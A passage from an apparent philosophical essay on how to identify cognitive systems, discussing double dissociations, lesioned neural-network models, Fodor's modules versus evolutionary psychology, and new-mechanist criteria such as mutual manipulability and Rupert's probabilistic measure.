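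Some of these swings probably reflect the small number of irregular nouns. The undamaged network got only 20 of 26 right, so each noun gained or lost changed its score by five percentage points. But a later study by Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow (2006), which Davies describes, used 122 irregular verbs and still found a double dissociation between regular and irregular verbs. They made 13,720 random lesions, each removing 1 per cent of the connections, and counted a dissociation only when a network kept at least 95 per cent of its normal performance on one type of verb and no more than 50 per cent on the other. Regular verbs were spared and irregular ones impaired in 126 networks, and one network showed the reverse.

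### How much the best explanation recovers

Davies uses these figures to make his reply more precise. T1 is the theory that one system handles both types of verb, T2 is the theory that each type has its own system, and DD is the observation of a double dissociation. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of T2 against T1 after the observation equal the earlier odds multiplied by Pr(DD | T2) / Pr(DD | T1), the probability of the observation if T2 is true divided by its probability if T1 is true. The larger this ratio, the more strongly the observation favours T2.

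If we pick two of Plunkett and Bandelow's damaged networks at random, the chance that they form a double dissociation is about 1.3 in a million. A double dissociation would therefore be strong evidence for two systems if it had even a modest chance of occurring under a two-system theory. Davies suggests estimating that chance by damaging a network with separate routes for the two types of verb.

This calculation is too favourable to the neuropsychologist, because it assumes that two patients turn up at random, whereas in practice researchers look through many patients for the interesting ones. Suppose that they examined 13,720 patients who were all like the damaged networks, and that the rarer pattern occurs at a rate of one in 13,720. They would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one patient with that pattern, and they would almost certainly find the more common one. A double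 dissociation would then be likely even if there were only one system, and finding it could favour T2 by a factor of no more than about 1.6. The rate of one in 13,720 is very uncertain, since it comes from a single network. But the calculation shows that a pair of published cases is weak evidence unless we also know how many patients researchers examined to find them.

In the simulation, one pattern was more than a hundred times as common as the other. Plunkett and Bandelow point out that theories with two separate routes do not predict such an imbalance. If clinicians found the two patterns about equally often, that would be considerably better evidence for two systems than the fact that both occur.

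Davies uses an imaginary brain with only two regions to argue that the location of the injuries also matters. If a single system is spread over both regions, two patients will form a double dissociation with a probability of 0.001. If there are two systems, they might be equally spread out, which gives the same probability, or each might have its own region. With separate regions, two patients injured in different regions would form a double dissociation with a probability of 0.1, and two injured in the same region never would. If the two arrangements are equally likely, and the patients are as likely to have injuries in the same region as in different ones, the overall probability with two systems is 0.0255. A double dissociation then favours two systems by a factor of 25.5, which rises to 50.5 if we also learn that the injuries were in different regions. The figures are made up, and knowing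 the regions adds nothing if the two systems are as likely as not to have swapped places from one patient to the other. But the example supports Teuber's decision to include the site of injury in his definition, even for researchers who are interested only in the mind.

Disorders of reading aloud show how hard it can be to choose between explanations of patients' symptoms. In *surface dyslexia*, people read regular words and invented ones well but mispronounce exceptions, for example by rhyming "pint" with "mint". In *phonological dyslexia*, they read real words well but cannot pronounce invented ones such as "slint". Coltheart's dual-route model explains the first pattern by damage to the route that looks up whole words and the second by damage to a route that applies rules for turning letters into sounds. In a rival network by Plaut and his colleagues, the direct route from spelling to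 sound can also learn exceptions, but it learns fewer in people who rely more on a route through meaning. Damage to the route through meaning then causes surface dyslexia only in those people. Coltheart objects that this is circular, since nobody measured how the patients read before they were injured. Davies does not try to decide between the two models. The double dissociation made both worth considering but is not enough to decide between them.

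Chater, a psychologist who has worked on such networks, concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for uncovering the structure of the mind, and that each case has to be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. He and Davies disagree less than it seems, since both deny that the pattern has any special logical force. The reply shows that double dissociations can still be used as evidence, which can be strong when researchers report how they found their patients and where the injuries were, but it doesn't show that two suitable patients are enough to establish two systems.

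Brain imaging doesn't avoid these difficulties. Researchers often infer that a region is specialised because it is active during one task and not another. Machery (2012), in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that such inferences are weaker than those based on dissociations in patients. That is a reason to keep studying patients, though the inferences drawn from them may still be weak.

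### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988) object in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations, and their objection does not rely on rare cases. This can happen when the process helps one task and hinders the other. Christopher Kello and his colleagues later built a network that behaves this way, as Davies describes. They varied one setting, which controls how strongly the intermediate units respond to their input. At low values the network did better on new items than on exceptions to the rules it had learned, and at high values it did better on the exceptions. Two "patients" who differed only in this setting would form a double dissociation.

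Shallice's crossover test rules out a single system only if losing part of that system never improves performance. This may not hold even for brain damage, where it seems a safe assumption. Juola and Plunkett found that lesions occasionally raised a network's score above its undamaged level by removing connections that had been causing errors.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a *reversed association* instead, which requires at least three conditions. Suppose that scores on task 1 are 40, 60 and 80 in conditions A, B and C, and scores on task 2 are 30, 50 and 35. Both scores rise from A to B, but from B to C task 1 rises while task 2 falls. If both tasks depended on a single process, and more of it always helped both, the scores could not move in opposite directions from B to C. If more of it always helped task 1 but hindered task 2, the scores could not both rise from A to B. So no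 single process explains the scores, as long as its effect on each task always goes in the same direction. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, test for multiple processes with a related method, state-trace analysis, which plots scores on one task against scores on another. If one process is enough, the points should fall along a single curve that only rises or only falls.

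Appealing to the best explanation works fairly well for patients such as HM and KF. The two men had injuries in different parts of the brain, and the proposal that they differed in a single quantity that helps people repeat digits but prevents them from learning would need independent support. The appeal works less well for small differences between conditions in healthy people, where a shift in strategy might easily help one task at the expense of another. Reversed association is the better test in such cases, but it shows only that more than one thing varies. The two things could be two settings of one network, so the test does not show that there are two systems or which parts belong to each.

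### Damaging the adder and the loop

The device with an adder A and a loop L shows that the criterion can fail to distinguish systems even when the facts are known. Destroying the device's parts can remove multiplication alone but never addition alone. This is only a single dissociation, so the two tasks do not count as having distinct systems under the criterion. By contrast, the adder and the thermometer T form a double dissociation, since destroying either leaves the other's task intact.

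Partial damage makes the device harder to interpret. If A gets one sum in ten wrong, the device still adds correctly 90 per cent of the time. But working out 3 × 4 takes four correct sums, so the device gets it right only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). The damage affects multiplication more than addition even though both use A, so someone who saw only the scores might easily blame L.

Damage to a connection can produce the missing half of the double dissociation. If we cut the wire that carries a user's numbers straight to A but leave the one that links A to L, the device can no longer add on request, but it still multiplies. Carruthers makes the same point about modules that share parts, which an injury may separate by breaking some of the links between them. Each of the device's tasks depends on something that the other doesn't need, as the inference requires, but the only part that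 addition alone needs is the wire that carries the user's numbers to A.

Separate modifiability is better at distinguishing A from L. Suppose that each of the four calls for 3 × 4 takes 5 milliseconds in L and 10 in A, for a total of 60. Slowing L by 5 milliseconds per call raises the total to 80, slowing A by the same amount also raises it to 80, and slowing both raises it to 100. The effects are additive, so A and L are correctly identified as two processes. But L is only part of what multiplies, and this result doesn't show that the system for multiplication consists of both A and L. A criterion for whether two things are different does not by itself determine the boundaries of either.

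Theorists still use dissociation as a test of distinctness. Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, proposes six basic operations that any organism or machine must perform to adapt to its surroundings, including judging whether something is good or bad for it and locating things in space. This theoretical paper reports no experiments, but it treats dissociation as the empirical test of whether two of these operations are distinct. Page leaves escaping from danger off the list because an animal may fail to escape in several separate ways, such as misjudging the threat or its location. Page also leaves out sensation, partly because it does not dissociate from the operations that use it. The device gives a reason to doubt that step, because its adder is a separate part even though the device cannot multiply without it.

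## Systems marked by restricted information or by evolved purpose

Damage and experimental changes can show that two parts of a mind differ, but not what kind of thing either part is. Fodor was most interested in parts that can use only restricted information, while evolutionary psychologists are interested in parts that natural selection shaped for particular jobs. Both call the parts they study "modules", so people often conflate the two views.

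### Fodor's marks of a module

Fodor first identifies faculties by their typical effects, so the language faculty is whatever machinery enables people to take in and use language. But he does not count every such faculty as a module. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, quote a passage in which he takes it for granted that thinking involves many functionally distinct parts and reserves the "modularity thesis" for "something more tendentious".

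The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the nine marks by which Fodor recognised modules. A module deals with a narrow subject matter, works automatically and quickly, and uses restricted information. Its intermediate steps are hidden from the rest of the mind, and its outputs are "shallow", meaning that they might classify something as a dog but not as a proton. It also has its own place in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a fixed timetable. A module need not have all nine marks, but it must have most of them to an appreciable degree. Speech perception, for example, has several of them. It is automatic, since English speakers can't hear English as mere noise. It is also fast, since people who repeat speech as they hear it lag only about a quarter of a second behind, roughly the length of a syllable.

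Fodor considered encapsulation, the restriction on what information a system can use, by far the most important mark. It also helps explain some of the others. A system with less information to consult can work faster, and one that can't use information about a person's goals will run whether or not the person wants it to.

The standard evidence for encapsulation is that visual illusions persist after viewers learn that they are illusions. Pietraszewski and Wertz use a drawing by the cognitive scientist Roger Shepard in which a large monster seems to chase a smaller one down a corridor, though the two figures are the same size on the page. An object casts a smaller image on the retina when it is farther away, so the visual system has to combine the size of the image with clues about distance. For small angles, an object's height is roughly its distance multiplied by the angle it fills (in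 radians). If each monster fills an angle of 0.1 and the lines of the corridor place one at 10 metres and the other at 20, their heights come out at 1 metre and 2 metres. This would be correct in a real corridor but is wrong for a flat page. One monster still looks bigger even after viewers measure the figures with a ruler and learn why the illusion occurs, because their visual system does not use that information.

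This restriction applies while the system is processing and allows for slower influences. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. According to the Encyclopedia, Western adults are more susceptible to it than many other people, and some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune. Years of looking at certain surroundings may therefore change how the visual system works, even though being told that the lines are equal does not.

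Encapsulation is easy to confuse with inaccessibility, which restricts the flow of information out of a system rather than into it. When we understand speech, for example, we are aware of what the speaker meant but not of the steps that led from the sounds to the meaning. A system can have one restriction without the other. If the device from the first section displayed the loop's running totals (3, 6, 9, 12), its intermediate steps would be accessible, but the loop would have no additional information to work with.

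Domain specificity concerns which questions a system answers rather than what information it may use to answer them. A system that only identified faces would be domain specific even if it used everything the person knew about who was in town. Conversely, a rule that infers q from "if p then q" and p needs only those two premises but applies to any subject. Fodor seems to have regarded such a rule as domain general, but Barrett and Kurzban call it domain specific because it accepts only statements of a particular form.

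### What tests of encapsulation assume

To test whether a system is encapsulated, a researcher finds relevant information that a person has and checks whether it changes what the system does. But the information may change only what the person reports. In an experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people who threw a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who threw a light one. The effect did not appear when participants in a follow-up study were told to go only by how far away the target looked, so the heavy ball had probably affected judgement rather than vision.

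A deeper difficulty is that the information may already be inside the system. If a cough replaces the "s" in "legislatures", listeners still hear the "s". This is compatible with encapsulation if the system for perceiving speech contains its own store of English words. But listeners also hear "_eel" as "wheel" in "the _eel is on the axle" and as "peel" in "the _eel is on the orange". Since both are English words, a store of words can't explain the choice, and listeners seem to have used the meaning of the sentence.

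We must therefore decide what belongs to a system before we can say whether it is encapsulated. In the McGurk effect, seeing a speaker's lips changes the syllable that people hear. This counts against the encapsulation of the speech perception system if that system processes only sound, but not if it also processes lip movements. Theorists can redraw a system's boundary only within limits. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, and there is no plausible specialised system for processing flashes and beeps together. Still, something other than encapsulation must determine the boundary.

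Encapsulation also leaves too many candidates. Visual processing could have three stages, each of which receives only the output of the stage before. Each stage would be encapsulated from the person's beliefs, but so would the first two together, the last two together, and all three. Lyons's conditions connect each candidate to a task. If the task is to get from the retinal image to the final output, only the three stages together could do it if nothing else in the mind computed anything.

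### Parts with an evolved job

Barrett and Kurzban identify a module by its evolved function, meaning the effect that led natural selection to favour it. They don't require any of Fodor's nine marks, just as biologists don't expect the skin, the liver and the eyes to share a set of features. Domain specificity follows from their view, because a system shaped to handle information in a particular way can only process information in a suitable form. Whether a module has the other marks depends on its function.

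They borrow the anthropologist Dan Sperber's distinction between a module's *proper domain*, the inputs it evolved to process, and its *actual domain*, whatever meets its input conditions today. The proper domain of a face recogniser might be human faces, while its actual domain would include anything similar enough to trigger it, perhaps a cartoon or the front of a car. Barrett has compared modules to enzymes. Many kinds of enzyme float in the same pool of molecules, and each acts only on those that fit its binding site. Similarly, a module might have access to much information but process only a little of it. A module therefore need not be encapsulated, and encapsulation would often handicap systems that make decisions, since a good decision may depend on hunger, danger and who else is present.

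Barrett and Kurzban use "specialised" in a different sense from Lyons. Their sense depends on why a system exists, while Lyons's depends on a complete description of what it computes now. If a system that evolved to recognise faces also identifies makes of car, Barrett and Kurzban can still call it specialised for faces. In Lyons's sense, it would specialise in some broader task that covers both. If an injury left the system unable to recognise anything, it would still have the evolved function of recognising faces, much as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. But it could not be Lyons's system for recognising faces, because it would no longer perform that task.

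Barrett and Kurzban defend the historical sense by criticising Fodor's view that his heart's function is its role in keeping him alive. They object that this can't explain why his heart has the structure it does, because the causes of that structure long predate his birth. The objection is fair if we want to know where a part came from. But it doesn't follow that we need a part's history to find out which parts of a living mind are recognising a face. William Harvey, for instance, worked out what the heart does without Darwin's explanation of why hearts exist, which came two centuries later.

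To find evidence for an evolved function, researchers usually start by analysing a problem that our ancestors faced and predicting what information a system for solving it should use. The best-known example is the proposed system for detecting cheats. In one experiment that Barrett and Kurzban discuss, people had to decide which cards to turn over to check the rule "If you have worked for 15 years then you receive a pension". Only somebody with 15 years' service and no pension breaks this rule, so the logical choice is to check those who have worked for 15 years and those without a pension. People who imagined themselves as workers tended to look for people denied a pension they had earned. People who imagined themselves as employers tended to look for undeserved pensions instead, even though these don't break the rule as stated. A system for detecting cheats should respond differently depending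 on who could be cheating whom, so this sensitivity to context doesn't count against a specialised system.

This result shows what information people use, but it is much weaker evidence about which parts of the mind use it. A general ability to reason about other people's interests might produce the same choices. Barrett and Kurzban acknowledge that researchers dispute the interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who reason poorly about social exchange also have other social impairments.

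Fears provide better evidence about evolutionary history, because what people fear often doesn't match what endangers them now. People readily come to fear snakes, which are very unlikely to harm most of them, but rarely come to fear electrical sockets. That pattern would be hard to explain if only present dangers had shaped the system. But we still learn more about why the system responds as it does than about what parts it has.

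### Does everything count as specialised?

Critics object that the evolutionary notion of a module is so weak that it applies to everything. The Encyclopedia calls this notion "an extreme case" of a permissive definition, and Barrett and Kurzban come close to agreeing with the critics. They write that all the brain's systems can be seen as modular because they carry out specific tasks, and that asking whether a given system is modular "is not useful". They would rather ask what the system computes.

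Barrett and Kurzban deny that this makes the notion of a module empty. A researcher who proposes a module has to name a function that would have helped our ancestors reproduce, and say which inputs the module accepts and in what form. In one line of research, for instance, people solved problems more accurately when given frequencies ("8 out of 10") than when given probabilities ("0.8"), though the two are mathematically equivalent. Barrett and Kurzban also accept that much of the mind may turn out to consist of systems with very general functions. These are good reasons to think that particular proposals can be tested, and so could turn out to be false. But they don't answer the objection to the general notion, because a condition that every part of the mind satisfies can't help us choose between parts.

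Pietraszewski and Wertz accept that the general claim is "boringly axiomatic". They argue that it seemed radical only because the two sides were describing the mind at different levels. The *intentional* level contains a person who has beliefs, pays attention and makes decisions. The *functional* level contains only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the *implementational* level contains physical things such as cells. Shepard's drawing can be described at all three levels. A viewer sees one monster as larger despite knowing that the two are the same size, a mechanism combines the size of an image with clues about distance, and cells fire in the retina and the visual cortex.

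Pietraszewski and Wertz argue that Fodor's modules belong to the intentional level. Fodor defined encapsulation by contrast with central systems, which can in principle draw on everything a person knows. Pietraszewski and Wertz regard these central systems as the familiar inner "you" under another name. At the functional level, there is no place where all the information comes together. Every mechanism takes some inputs and not others, so all mechanisms are equally encapsulated. When evolutionary psychologists said that the whole mind consists of modules, they meant that it consists of mechanisms with functions. Their critics thought they meant that it consists of rigid reflexes with nothing in control of them, which would be hard to believe. Two of these critics, Chiappe and Gardner, objected that people facing a new problem sometimes "actually have to think" about it. Pietraszewski and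 Wertz reply that evolved mechanisms do the thinking too.

This diagnosis explains much of the dispute, especially the assumption that only automatic processes can be products of evolution. It is less convincing about encapsulation. We can say that the mechanism that computes the monsters' sizes does not take the belief that they are equal as an input. This claim is about two mechanisms and doesn't require an inner "you". Pietraszewski and Wertz agree that such a claim would make sense at the functional level, but they insist that Fodor meant something else. Perhaps he did, but the weaker claim is enough to describe the illusion, and it is the one that researchers test in experiments. It is also not a tautology, because although every mechanism must lack some information, we can only find out through research whether this one lacks that belief.

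In a 2024 reply summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Egeland argues that they misdescribe the debate in another way. Most defenders of a thoroughly modular mind require modules to be domain specific as well as functionally specialised, and some of their opponents attack domain specificity rather than encapsulation. If so, the two sides still have a real disagreement even when everyone agrees to talk about mechanisms.

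The appeal to levels also doesn't tell us how to divide a mind into parts. Pietraszewski and Wertz point out that the digestive system, the small intestine and the tiny projections that line the intestine can each count as a mechanism. They conclude that there are as many mechanisms as there are ways of describing functions, and that asking how many there are is not very meaningful. Two tests limit the descriptions. A proposed mechanism must be one that could have evolved, given the conditions that recurred over many generations, and the mechanism as described must be able to solve the problem. The second test could be applied to any system, but the first is specific to evolutionary psychology and causes problems when a skill is too recent to have evolved.

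### Recognising a colleague in the wrong place

Barrett and Kurzban repeat Sperber's example of somebody who instantly recognises a colleague in the corridor at work but recognises the same person slowly, or not at all, in a foreign airport. The face-recognition system may use expectations about who is likely to be around, or those expectations may only affect a later decision, as with the heavy ball. If the system does use them, it is not encapsulated, and Fodor would have a strong reason not to call it a module. For Barrett and Kurzban it is still specialised, and the location is just one of its inputs. It can also satisfy Lyons's isolability condition. People do recognise faces in unexpected places, so the system can apparently identify a face without help from their expectations, though perhaps less quickly.

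Here Lyons's condition gives the more sensible answer about which parts recognise the colleague, because it allows a part to use outside help that it could do without. Fodor also wanted to find the parts of the mind that science has a good chance of understanding. According to a passage the Encyclopedia quotes, science needs subsystems that behave in isolation "in something like the way that they behave in situ". This requirement is stricter than isolability. A face system that works much more slowly without expectations can still do its task alone, but a researcher who studied it in isolation would be misled about how it normally works.

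### Reading

As the first section described, learning to read produces a specialised brain region, even though reading is too recent to have evolved. Barrett and Kurzban describe three ways a skill like this could develop from an evolved ability to recognise objects.

- The system for recognising objects develops just as it would have done before writing existed. Letters happen to meet its input conditions, so it processes them too.
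- Learning to read changes the system for recognising objects, but the same system continues to handle both words and objects.
- Intense practice causes a new system to split off. A developmental process that evolved to produce systems for skills such as tracking animals treats reading as another case of the same kind.

On the first two accounts, damage should impair word and object recognition together, but on the third, a person could lose one and keep the other. Barrett and Kurzban think the third account is highly plausible, though their general view doesn't depend on it. They apply the same reasoning to chess. Even if chess skill grows out of a process that normally builds social skills, grandmasters need not be socially gifted, because their chess system could be separate by adulthood.

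The third account is hard to fit to Barrett and Kurzban's definition of a module. Selection may have favoured the process that produces new systems, but it never favoured a system for reading. Barrett and Kurzban reply, in effect, that the reading system is a new instance of an old type, just as one evolved process produces millions of hair follicles and the immune system makes responses to germs that no ancestor met. But they distinguish the reading system from the system for objects by what each can do after damage, not by its evolved purpose. Pietraszewski and Wertz's test is stricter, because it allows a mechanism to take in evolutionary novelties only as a side effect of its evolved structure.

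Lyons does not require a system to have any particular history. If the third account is true, the parts that turn print into words can be a cognitive system as long as they meet his three conditions, even if they include early visual processes that object recognition also uses. If either of the other accounts is true, a single system recognises both words and objects, and recognising printed words is only part of what it computes. A learned reading system lacks the fixed developmental timetable that is one of Fodor's marks of a module, but it may well have enough of the other marks to be a module to some degree, since skilled reading is fast and it is hard to look at a familiar word without reading it.

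The best evidence for a separate reading system would be patients who show a double dissociation between recognising words and recognising objects. Many reading disorders provide little such evidence because they affect the later steps that turn spelling into sound, rather than the recognition of letters and words.

A failure to find such patients would be hard to interpret. Barrett and Kurzban warn that injuries rarely follow the boundaries between the brain's systems neatly. They compare the damage to hitting a computer's motherboard with a hammer, which would probably not remove one function cleanly even though the board has distinct components. So if every patient who lost the ability to recognise words also lost the ability to recognise objects, there might be only one system, or two close enough together for the same injuries to damage both.

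## Systems as whatever contributes to the thing being explained

Fodor and the evolutionary psychologists look for parts of a particular kind, whereas the philosophers of science called the new mechanists allow any kind of part. They start with something that needs explaining, which they call a *phenomenon*, and include in its mechanism every part whose activity contributes to it.

In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich give the example of a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. Sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, which passes through other neurons to the motor neurons and then the muscles. These neurons and muscles are all part of the mechanism for backing up. Digestion goes on inside the same body but presumably contributes nothing to the movement, so it is not part of that mechanism. On this view,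 a mechanism is always for something the worm does, so there is no mechanism of the worm as a whole.

Mechanisms in this sense are very common, and driving has one too. The new mechanists therefore can't explain the contrast between driving and reading other minds, but they offer a way to decide which parts belong to a mechanism once someone has chosen a phenomenon to explain.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

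Craver's test from 2007, *mutual manipulability*, applies to parts that lie within the system and are active during the phenomenon. It has two steps.

1. Stimulate or inhibit the part, and see whether the activity of the whole changes.
2. Change the activity of the whole, usually by starting the task, and see whether the activity of the part changes.

Craver counts a part as a component if changing the part changes how the task is performed and performing the task changes the part. He counts it as irrelevant if neither change occurs (quoted in Baumgartner and Casini, 2025, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*). This test does not decide cases where only one change occurs, but in practice philosophers who use it exclude those parts too. Craver excludes the changes in blood flow that accompany mental work because they fail the first condition. Gravity fails the second because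 performing a memory task does not change gravity, although changing gravity's influence on the brain could change how someone performs the task (Krickel, *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*).

The device with an adder A, a loop L, a thermometer T and a power supply P gives the following results when the phenomenon is multiplying 3 by 4.

| Part | Change the part | Start the multiplication |
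|---|---|---|
| A | If every sum is 1 too large, the device returns 16 instead of 12 | A goes from idle to adding four times |
| L | If L makes five calls instead of four, the device returns 15 | L goes from idle to calling A |
| T | Whatever happens to T, the device returns 12 | T carries on as before |
| P | If the current stops, the device returns nothing | P delivers more current |

The test correctly includes A and L and excludes T, but it also includes P, which computes nothing. P would fail the second step only if it delivered the same current whatever the other parts were doing, which most power supplies don't do.

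Craver knew of a similar problem with the heart. In a word-stem task, people see the first few letters of a word and complete it. They can't do this if their heart stops, and a gruelling enough version of the task would change their heartbeat. The heart therefore passes both steps, though nobody thinks it helps explain how people complete words.

The usual repair is to ask how *specific* the part's influence is, an approach Krickel credits to Craver and to later work by Hewitson, Kaplan and Sutton. Stopping the heart prevents someone from completing words, but no adjustment of the heartbeat will make them choose one word rather than another. If A's sums are all too large by some amount *e*, the device returns 12 + 4*e*. An experimenter can therefore change the answer in small steps by adjusting A, whereas adjusting the current mostly determines whether the device gives an answer.

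This repair excludes P and the heart, but specificity is a matter of degree. A slightly low voltage might make A drop certain digits and so produce particular wrong answers. Attention may also have a fairly specific influence on perception. The repair works well for extreme cases, but we still have to decide how much specificity is enough.

### What it means to change the whole

Critics have also objected to the second step. Craver required each change to be an *ideal intervention*, a notion he took from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention on the whole could affect a part only through its effect on the whole. But the device's multiplying consists of what A and L do, so changing it means changing what at least one of them does. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that ideal interventions on a phenomenon are impossible.

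Krickel avoids the problem by dividing the phenomenon into stages. An early stage, in which the device receives 3 and 4, causes A to start adding. A's sums then cause a later stage, in which the device delivers 12. Both steps can now be tested as ordinary cause and effect, and A is part of the whole process without causing it or being its effect.

Craver and colleagues propose a similar criterion. They treat the phenomenon as a process that leads from an input to an output, and they count an activity as a component if three experiments succeed. In the first, blocking the activity after the input has arrived must prevent or alter the output. In the second, stimulating the activity must produce the output. In the third, the activity must occur when the input leads to the output normally. The activity in the first two experiments must also be of the same kind, and in roughly the same range,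 as in the third.

In the device, L passes all three experiments. A fails the second because it can't produce a product unless L makes the calls. P also fails it because extra current doesn't start a multiplication. Craver and colleagues accept that real components can fail some of the experiments. For example, removing one kidney may not change the concentration of the blood, because the other kidney compensates. They therefore claim only that passing is enough to show that something is a component.

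Baumgartner and Casini object that such a test can never show that something is *not* a component. The device is an example, since the test does not settle whether T is a component and does not distinguish A from P. They also object that the new test reduces the relation between a mechanism and its parts to ordinary causation. That matters less here, because we want to know which parts turn the inputs into the outputs, whatever we call the relation. But a criterion for the boundaries of a system has to exclude some things, so the older test is still more useful here, despite its flaws.

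### Arms, legs and other trivial components

Some philosophers have used mutual manipulability to investigate whether thinking sometimes extends beyond the brain. In 2012, David Kaplan applied it to an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks. They kept looking back and forth between the original and their copy instead of memorising the whole pattern. Giving people the task changed their eye movements, and making them fix their gaze slowed their copying considerably. Kaplan concluded that the eye movements were components of the memory behaviour.

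Krickel points out that the same reasoning applies to people's arms. Holding their arms still would disrupt the copying, and changing the pattern would change how their arms move. Similarly, legs are components of the mechanism for finding the way out of a maze. But nobody on either side of the debate thinks this shows that thinking happens in the limbs. She calls this problem the "Challenge of Trivial Extendedness".

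Specificity doesn't help, because nudging someone's arm as they place a block changes the copy in a small and particular way. Arms are components of the mechanism for copying blocks by hand, but researchers are studying this behaviour only as an instance of a more general capacity, working memory, and arms don't seem to be part of that.

Krickel therefore adds that a component counts as cognitive only if it is *behaviour unspecific*, meaning that it belongs to the mechanism whichever kinds of input and output experimenters choose to test a capacity such as working memory. If people told a computer where to put each block instead of moving the blocks themselves, they would still use working memory but not their arms, so the arms are not cognitive components.

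The eye movements are a harder case. People who copied the pattern by touch while blindfolded would probably not make them, but it isn't clear that people could do the task that way. Gesture may be the best candidate for a cognitive component outside the brain. People gesture while solving several kinds of spatial problem, and they do worse when experimenters forbid it. But one version of the task that people solved without gesturing would be enough to exclude gestures, and no finite set of experiments can easily show that gestures occur in every version. Krickel accepts that claims about brain regions face the same difficulty.

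Her condition may also exclude too much. Different people may use different mechanisms for the same capacity, and she allows for this by applying the condition separately to each type of person, such as memory experts and novices. But one person may recall 3 × 4 from memory and work out 17 × 24 step by step. Neither recall nor step-by-step calculation would then appear in every instance of multiplication, although each produces the answer when that person uses it.

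### Mechanisms that tend to contribute together

Whereas Krickel compares different tests of one capacity, Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, compares many kinds of behaviour. Rupert proposes that a cognitive system is a collection of mechanisms that contribute to these behaviours in overlapping groups. The mechanisms are fairly small parts, such as one that detects edges in an image. He proposes this because he thinks human intelligence gets its flexibility from having many parts that can work together in various combinations.

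He makes the idea precise using conditional probabilities. For any two mechanisms X and Y and any kind of behaviour, P(X | Y) is the probability that X contributes to that behaviour given that Y does. If Y contributes on 80 occasions and X contributes on 60 of those, P(X | Y) is 60/80, or 0.75.

1. List the mechanisms that have made a distinctive contribution to a person's intelligent behaviour.
2. Take every group of two or more mechanisms and every way of splitting it in two. For each kind of behaviour, find the probability that one side of the split contributes given that the other side does.
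3. Rank these probabilities and look for a clear gap between the high ones and the low ones.
4. Count how often each mechanism appears in the entries above the gap. If a second gap separates the mechanisms that appear often from the rest, those above it make up the cognitive system.

The lists quickly become very long as mechanisms are added. Rupert calculates that four mechanisms and one kind of behaviour give 50 probabilities, and by the same reasoning ten mechanisms would give 57,002. A smaller example that considers only pairs can show how the measure works.

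Suppose we observe someone finding their way, having conversations and cooking, 100 times each. Let V be a visual mechanism, W a mechanism for working memory, and M a paper map. When the person is finding their way, V contributes every time, W 80 times and M 20 times, including 16 times when W and M both contribute. In conversation, V and W contribute 90 times each, including 85 times when both contribute. In cooking, V contributes every time and W 90 times. M never contributes to conversation or cooking.

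| | Finding the way | Conversation | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(V given W) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| P(W given V) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| P(V given M) | 1.00 | – | – |
| P(W given M) | 0.80 | – | – |
| P(M given V) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| P(M given W) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Eight entries lie above the clear gap between 0.80 and 0.20. V and W each appear in seven of them, and the map, M, appears in only two, so V and W belong to the system and the map does not. The map is excluded because it helps with only one kind of behaviour, not because it is outside the body. Rupert allows that a phone someone used for nearly everything might be part of that person's cognitive system.

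The word "distinctive" in the first step excludes background conditions. Oxygen would otherwise get a very high score, because it contributes whenever anything else does. But it contributes to every process in the body, including those unrelated to intelligence. Similarly, the device's power supply supports all three tasks in the same way. Light is a harder case, because it makes a special contribution to vision. Rupert replies that light is not a lasting mechanism, because each bit of it interacts with a person once and is gone.

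Felipe De Brigard objected that a record of past contributions may include mechanisms that no longer do anything, because brains change. As people age, for example, they come to perform some tasks with areas nearer the front of the brain. Rupert responded by also counting what a mechanism would contribute in realistic situations that haven't arisen. A mechanism that can still contribute then stays in the system, while one that has lost its connections drops out.

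Rupert is explicit that he wants to find a person's whole cognitive system, not the subsystem for a particular task such as recognising faces. He suspects that different relations hold a subsystem together. His measure is therefore a rival to mutual manipulability only on the question of what is part of the mind at all. Applied to the device, it would group A with L, since they always contribute together to multiplication, and leave out T, which always works alone. It wouldn't tell us that A can add without L. (Strictly, the measure doesn't apply to the device, because Rupert restricts it to systems with a wide range of behaviour.)

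The measure also depends on how we classify behaviour. Suppose we divide finding the way into four kinds (on foot, by bicycle, by car and by boat), with the same probabilities for each. V and W now appear 16 times each and the map 8 times. The map's score has risen from less than a third of theirs to half, although nothing about the person has changed. Rupert begins with intuitive categories and expects later research to correct them.

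### Sorting tasks by mechanisms and mechanisms by tasks

Both Krickel and Rupert need to know when two tasks draw on the same capacity. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022) argue in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* that researchers can't answer this without knowing something about mechanisms, and can't identify mechanisms without knowing something about tasks. (A *cognitive ontology* is a list of the capacities that make up the mind.) They describe three problems that together form this circle.

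The *operationalisation problem* is how to justify the claim that a task measures a particular capacity. In the stop-signal task, people press a key when they see a stimulus, such as a face, unless a signal tells them not to. In the Simon task, they sometimes have to press a left button when something appears on the right. Psychologists use both to measure "response inhibition", the ability to hold back an action. But the Simon task might measure how people choose between responses. Nobody can observe the capacity apart from such tasks, so researchers often check whether the two tasks engage the same mechanism in the brain.

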